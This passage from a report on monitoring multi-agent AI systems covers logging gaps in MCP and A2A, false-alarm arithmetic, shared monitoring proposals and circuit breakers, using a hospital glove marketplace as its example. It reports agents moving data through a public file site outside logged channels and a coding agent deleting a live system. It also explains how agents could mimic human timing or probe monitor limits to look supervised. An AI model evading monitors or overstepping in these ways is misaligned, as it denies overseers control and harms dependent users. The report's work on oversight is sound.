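The identity information in requests is also incomplete. In the July version of MCP, every request carries the name and version of the client software (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If all 400 hospitals use the same application, all their requests carry the same name. That version also removed the session identifier, which a server could have used to group one client's calls. The developers of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, have proposed passing along an identifier for the user who delegated authority to the agent. This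 would show who was responsible, but not when that user last checked on the agent.

MCP and A2A record some requests for human input. An MCP tool can return the result "input_required", and the client then repeats its call with the answers attached. In A2A, a paused agent's task moves to a similar state, as LangChain's documentation shows. These states give a monitor possible times for the last human act. However, a client that approves everything automatically could attach the same answer a person would. The states also don't show when a person interrupted an agent or watched without needing to act.

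### Who holds the records

A model's developer sees the requests sent to the model but may not know how they relate to each other. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding product, Claude Code. For agents that customers build on its models, it can't reliably link separate requests into sessions, and it can't see whether anyone reviews the results.

A marketplace operator can see both sides of the deals made there, but not what the agents do elsewhere, and a hospital can see even less. The A2A protocol now lets a client list its tasks, but the Agentic AI Foundation notes that the list includes only tasks the client has permission to see. The cloud company that hosts an agent can measure how much traffic the agent sends and when, but encryption may hide the content.

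Some actions appear in none of these logs. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's own log shows the command that starts a script, but not the files the script opens or the servers it contacts. It cites a case disclosed by OpenAI in which agents had to build a spreadsheet together using only local files. A fault prevented them from reading one another's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting site. An interaction graph built from direct messages would not include that exchange.

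AgentSpy closes part of this gap by recording every program, file and network connection from outside the agent, at the operating-system level. It did not slow the agents significantly. But it has to run on the same machine as the agent, and one machine's record shows only that the agent downloaded a file, not which agent uploaded it.

Agents on people's own computers are the hardest to observe. One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that such an agent leaves the same traces as a human user of that computer. But the agent's model usually runs in the cloud, and another expert called monitoring traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". This traffic can reveal that an agent is running, but not which other agents it deals with or whether its owner is paying attention.

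### Time between human interventions

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code are the best published data on how long agents work without human input. But they measure individual turns, so the median of about 45 seconds could badly understate how long a scheduled agent runs between human interventions. If an agent wakes every half hour overnight and works for 45 seconds each time, its median turn is 45 seconds even though nobody has intervened for nine hours.

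People can intervene less often without paying less attention. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because Claude needed less help.

People were less involved in complex work. On customers' simplest tasks, 87% of the agents' tool calls showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds. Claude classified the tool calls, and in a sample that Anthropic checked, it sometimes found human involvement where there was none but almost never missed real involvement. One reason for these errors is that a transcript can contain the words of a person who isn't directing the agent, such as the writer of a message the agent is moderating.

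The delay before someone answers an agent's question could be a better measure of T, the time until a person looks and is able to act. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. If an agent asks a question at 11 p.m. and nobody answers until 7 a.m., it was probably unsupervised for those eight hours. An operator could easily log these delays, but couldn't use them to measure T for an agent that never asks questions.

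### Proposals for shared monitoring

A problem too small for any one owner to notice can be obvious in the combined data from all owners. Suppose the daily glove order at each of 400 hospitals normally varies by 15%, and one morning every hospital's agent orders 10% more than usual. Each hospital's monitor would miss the rise because it is within ordinary variation. But if the hospitals are of equal size and their orders normally vary independently, the total varies by only 15%/√400, or 0.75%, so a 10% rise is more than 13 standard deviations. Even if orders normally have a correlation of 0.02 between hospitals, the rise is more than four standard deviations.

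Bollinger and colleagues describe the same blind spot in commercial software. A vendor's agent may work for hundreds of client organisations, none of which can see what it does for the others, and the vendor has no obligation to tell them.

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) discusses a remedy from the Singapore Consensus, which is to keep logs in a common format, like an aircraft's flight recorder. The logs would capture the sequence of decisions without exposing a company's proprietary logic. Investigators could combine them to find anomalies that no single agent can detect, such as a coordinated attack. A flight recorder mainly helps after a crash, so the logs would also have to reach a monitor quickly for anyone to intervene in time.

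Tomašev and colleagues propose continuous monitoring within a controlled market. Every transaction would go into a ledger where each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, so later changes can be detected. Several independent bodies with trained staff would have the authority to investigate and intervene. Automated tools would have to do much of the monitoring because the agents could interact too often for people to follow. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a central system creates a risk, since anyone who captured it could switch off the safeguards.

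Bollinger and colleagues propose an international network, independent of AI developers, which would need less cooperation. It would collect public evidence such as transcripts that users share, incident reports and signs that software is copying itself, and it could start now with philanthropic funding. They concede that public evidence alone isn't enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. It would be even less useful for finding two hospital agents that negotiate overnight within their permissions, because nothing about that looks wrong from outside.

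The marketplace is therefore the most practical place to start monitoring. It logs both sides of each exchange and can set rules for entry. An outside auditor would still need access to the log, since the marketplace may earn more when agents trade more.

### When people stop checking

In the glove marketplace, suppose people on each side check a random 40% of messages before they go out. A checked message takes 40 minutes and an unchecked one takes 20 seconds. Each message leads to 0.9 replies on average. Over six months, people gradually lose interest until they check only 5%. The table shows how the main measurements would change.

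| Measurement | 40% checked | 5% checked |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per human check | 2.5 | 20 |
| Message and reply both unchecked | 36% | 90% |
| Matching ratio R between unchecked messages | 1 | 1 |
| Median reply time | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Replies that take 40 minutes | 40% | 5% |
| Branching ratio, all messages | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Branching ratio, unchecked replies only | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Reciprocity | High | High |

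R stays at 1 because people withdraw at random on both sides. The median reply time doesn't change because most replies were already unchecked, but the share of slow replies falls sharply. The ordinary branching ratio stays the same because a check delays a reply without preventing it. Counting only unchecked replies does show the change, with the average unsupervised chain growing from about 2.2 messages to 6.9. Reciprocity stays high because negotiation goes both ways whether or not a person checks the messages.

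The timing of an individual account's messages might change too. If people check messages only during the day, a negotiation that needs a check at night has to wait until morning. As checks become rarer, more negotiations continue overnight, and the gaps between the account's messages may become more regular. An agent running on a laptop that its owner closes each evening would not show this change.

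Price swings might not show for months that the human buyers have left. If those buyers had been rejecting absurd orders, their absence would matter only when the agents next produced some, perhaps after a rumour of a shortage. The swings could then grow, but a real shortage could have the same effect.

An adaptive baseline for the whole market would probably adjust to such a slow change. Each hospital's records might show abrupt breaks, for instance when a buyer switched on automatic approval. But an analyst would need to rule out other causes, such as a new, faster reviewer.

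### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 windows of activity, of which 1% are machine-only. It detects 90% of those and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. It therefore raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

If each window covers one hospital for one hour, the marketplace produces 10,000 windows in 25 hours. An analyst would need more than 19 hours to review the resulting alarms at two minutes each.

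For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.9%. The monitor could instead require two measurements to agree. If both have the same error rates and their errors are independent, they produce 81 correct alarms and about 25 false ones, so 77% are right. But a busy day can trigger both. If the second measurement also goes off in half of the first one's false alarms, about 248 false alarms remain and 25% of alarms are right.

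The alarms could still show how common machine-only activity is overall. If a is the share of windows with an alarm, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share that is machine-only is

p = (a − f)/(d − f)

In the example, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05), or 1%. But the estimate is very sensitive to f. An analyst who wrongly believes that f is 4% would get 2.2%, and one who believes it is 5.5% would get 0.4%.

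No published study appears to have measured d and f for machine-only activity among deployed agents. Even in computer security, defenders don't currently record whether an attack involved AI, according to an expert cited by Bollinger and colleagues. Another expert, describing years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically, said "we never really succeeded at that". Rules that people had written for known threats worked better.

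AgentSpy's rules detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 harmless runs. That is encouraging, but rules with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 50 runs. The test therefore can't rule out the false-alarm rate that caused so much trouble in the glove market.

A marketplace could create its own labelled data. With the owners' consent, it could ask some buyers to leave their agents alone on certain nights and others to record every check. It could also send owners unannounced requests to pause an agent and time how long they take to comply, which would measure T directly. These exercises would need to be large. With only 100 human-mediated windows, it would be hard to tell a false alarm rate of 1% from one of 2%, because the expected difference is a single false alarm. The exercises also wouldn't show how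 well the monitor detects agents that try to avoid it.

### Careless approval and imitation

A complete log can still mislead if people approve requests without reading them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) argues that groups of agents make this more likely because they generate more requests and no single screen shows the whole chain of actions across agents. Some systems also treat silence as approval, so a request sent on a Friday evening may go through before anyone reads it on Monday. Nguyen and colleagues used AI to help compile their list of threats and do not measure how often such failures happen.

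Bollinger and colleagues heard a similar warning in their interviews, that people review agents' work less critically as the agents prove useful. They cite a December 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine task and deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They link the problem to developers who let agents change code without review.

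A log should therefore distinguish a person's click from an automatic approval or an expired time limit. An operator could test whether people read requests before approving them by occasionally inserting a harmless one that a careful buyer would reject, such as an order for gloves in a size nobody makes. Approval time is weaker evidence. Someone who approves a ten-page contract in two seconds hasn't read it, but someone who takes ten minutes may have been away from the desk.

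Agents could also learn to look supervised. One of Bollinger's experts said that once defenders looked for regular gaps, attackers began to randomise the timing of their programs, and defenders then tried to identify the randomising algorithms. Another said that an agent may not need to hide, because a long task done in ordinary steps can have the same timing as human work.

Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed limit, so they propose hidden triggers that change over time. An agent that can see when a monitor responds could find a fixed limit between 1 and 1,000 messages an hour in about ten trials, if each trial halves the remaining range. Changing the limit prevents this but makes it harder for honest owners to comply or to challenge an alarm.

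Imitating human timing has a drawback for the agent. If it waits 40 minutes before every reply, people have more time to intervene, provided somebody is checking.

### Privacy

The five fields would reveal a lot about the hospitals. A competitor who saw only the times of messages might work out which hospital was running short of gloves. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that encryption does not prevent this, because the frequency, volume and timing of messages can still reveal a company's intentions.

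A marketplace could replace names with codes that only an auditor can match to owners, and publish only totals. However, totals can hide the cases a monitor is meant to catch. Anthropic's study left out any type of activity that too few customers engaged in. This protects those customers, but it would also leave out two agents caught in an unusual loop. An auditor would need a way to examine individual records after an alarm, with limits on who may examine them and how long they are kept.

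### Pauses, delays and speed limits

At the error rates in the example, the monitor triggers a response wrongly 5.5 times for each time it does so correctly. A response is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents at least 5.5 times as much harm when correct as it causes when mistaken. Asking the owner to confirm that someone is watching could easily pass this test. Shutting down the whole market might leave hospitals without gloves, so it would require a much more reliable alarm.

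Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers with several levels. The mildest would slow particular agents or charge them more per transaction, and the most severe would pause all non-essential activity until people had examined the anomaly. Triggers could include a rapid rise in transactions between agents or one group controlling an unusual share of resources. The paper does not test these proposals.

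Financial markets already use automatic pauses. During the Flash Crash of 2010, a five-second pause interrupted trading among the fast accounts. This one case can't show what would have happened without the pause. A person can react within five seconds but can hardly find out what is wrong in that time.

In 2016, US regulators allowed a new exchange to delay orders by 350 microseconds by routing them through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. Johnson explains that the aim was to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders, and warned at the time that nobody knew how the delay would affect the market as a whole. The delay was nearly 3,000 times shorter than the one second a person needs to react, so it could not have brought people back into the loop.

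A speed limit for that purpose has to account for how often people check. A marketplace would have to space an agent's replies 54 minutes apart to allow no more than ten steps during nine unattended hours. A much weaker limit may do nothing. Moltbook's cap of 100 comments a day had no visible effect on overall activity. The newest version of MCP puts the tool's name in a header of each request, so an operator could, for example, limit payments more strictly than searches.

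Restarting a marketplace also needs care, because agents may react to a night's worth of held messages released all at once as a burst of new demand. In Johnson's Suncor example, sudden price changes followed bunches of delayed reports. Releasing the messages gradually and canceling expired offers would be safer.

A pause may not stop everything an agent has started. Tomašev and colleagues want a stop command to cover tasks that an agent has delegated to others, which requires a record of every delegation. In a market with many owners, the operator can close its own channel, but agents may continue elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did with the file-hosting site.

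### Harmless and intended autonomy

Much machine-only activity needs no response. Anthropic had Claude rate almost a million actions by customers' agents for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine checks of computer systems during heartbeats averaged 8.0 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk. Automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Owners set up these agents to work without supervision. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared irreversible.

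Anthropic argues against rules that would require people to approve every action, because such rules could slow work down without making it safer. It thinks the priority should be that people can monitor the agent effectively and step in when necessary. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but its argument is supported by the fact that people can approve actions carelessly.

A marketplace could have owners declare in advance what their agents may do unattended. A hospital might allow its agent to run unattended from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m., spend up to $2,000 and exchange up to 30 messages with any one supplier. The monitor would then raise an alarm when the agent exceeded these limits, rather than whenever no person was present. This would avoid many false alarms without the need to infer what the owner intended.

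The limits should also cover what agents do together. Anthropic rated each action separately, so its low risk scores can't rule out harmful loops like the one between the two booksellers. The marketplace could catch such a loop by limiting how far a price may move before a person confirms it, however many agents contributed to the change.
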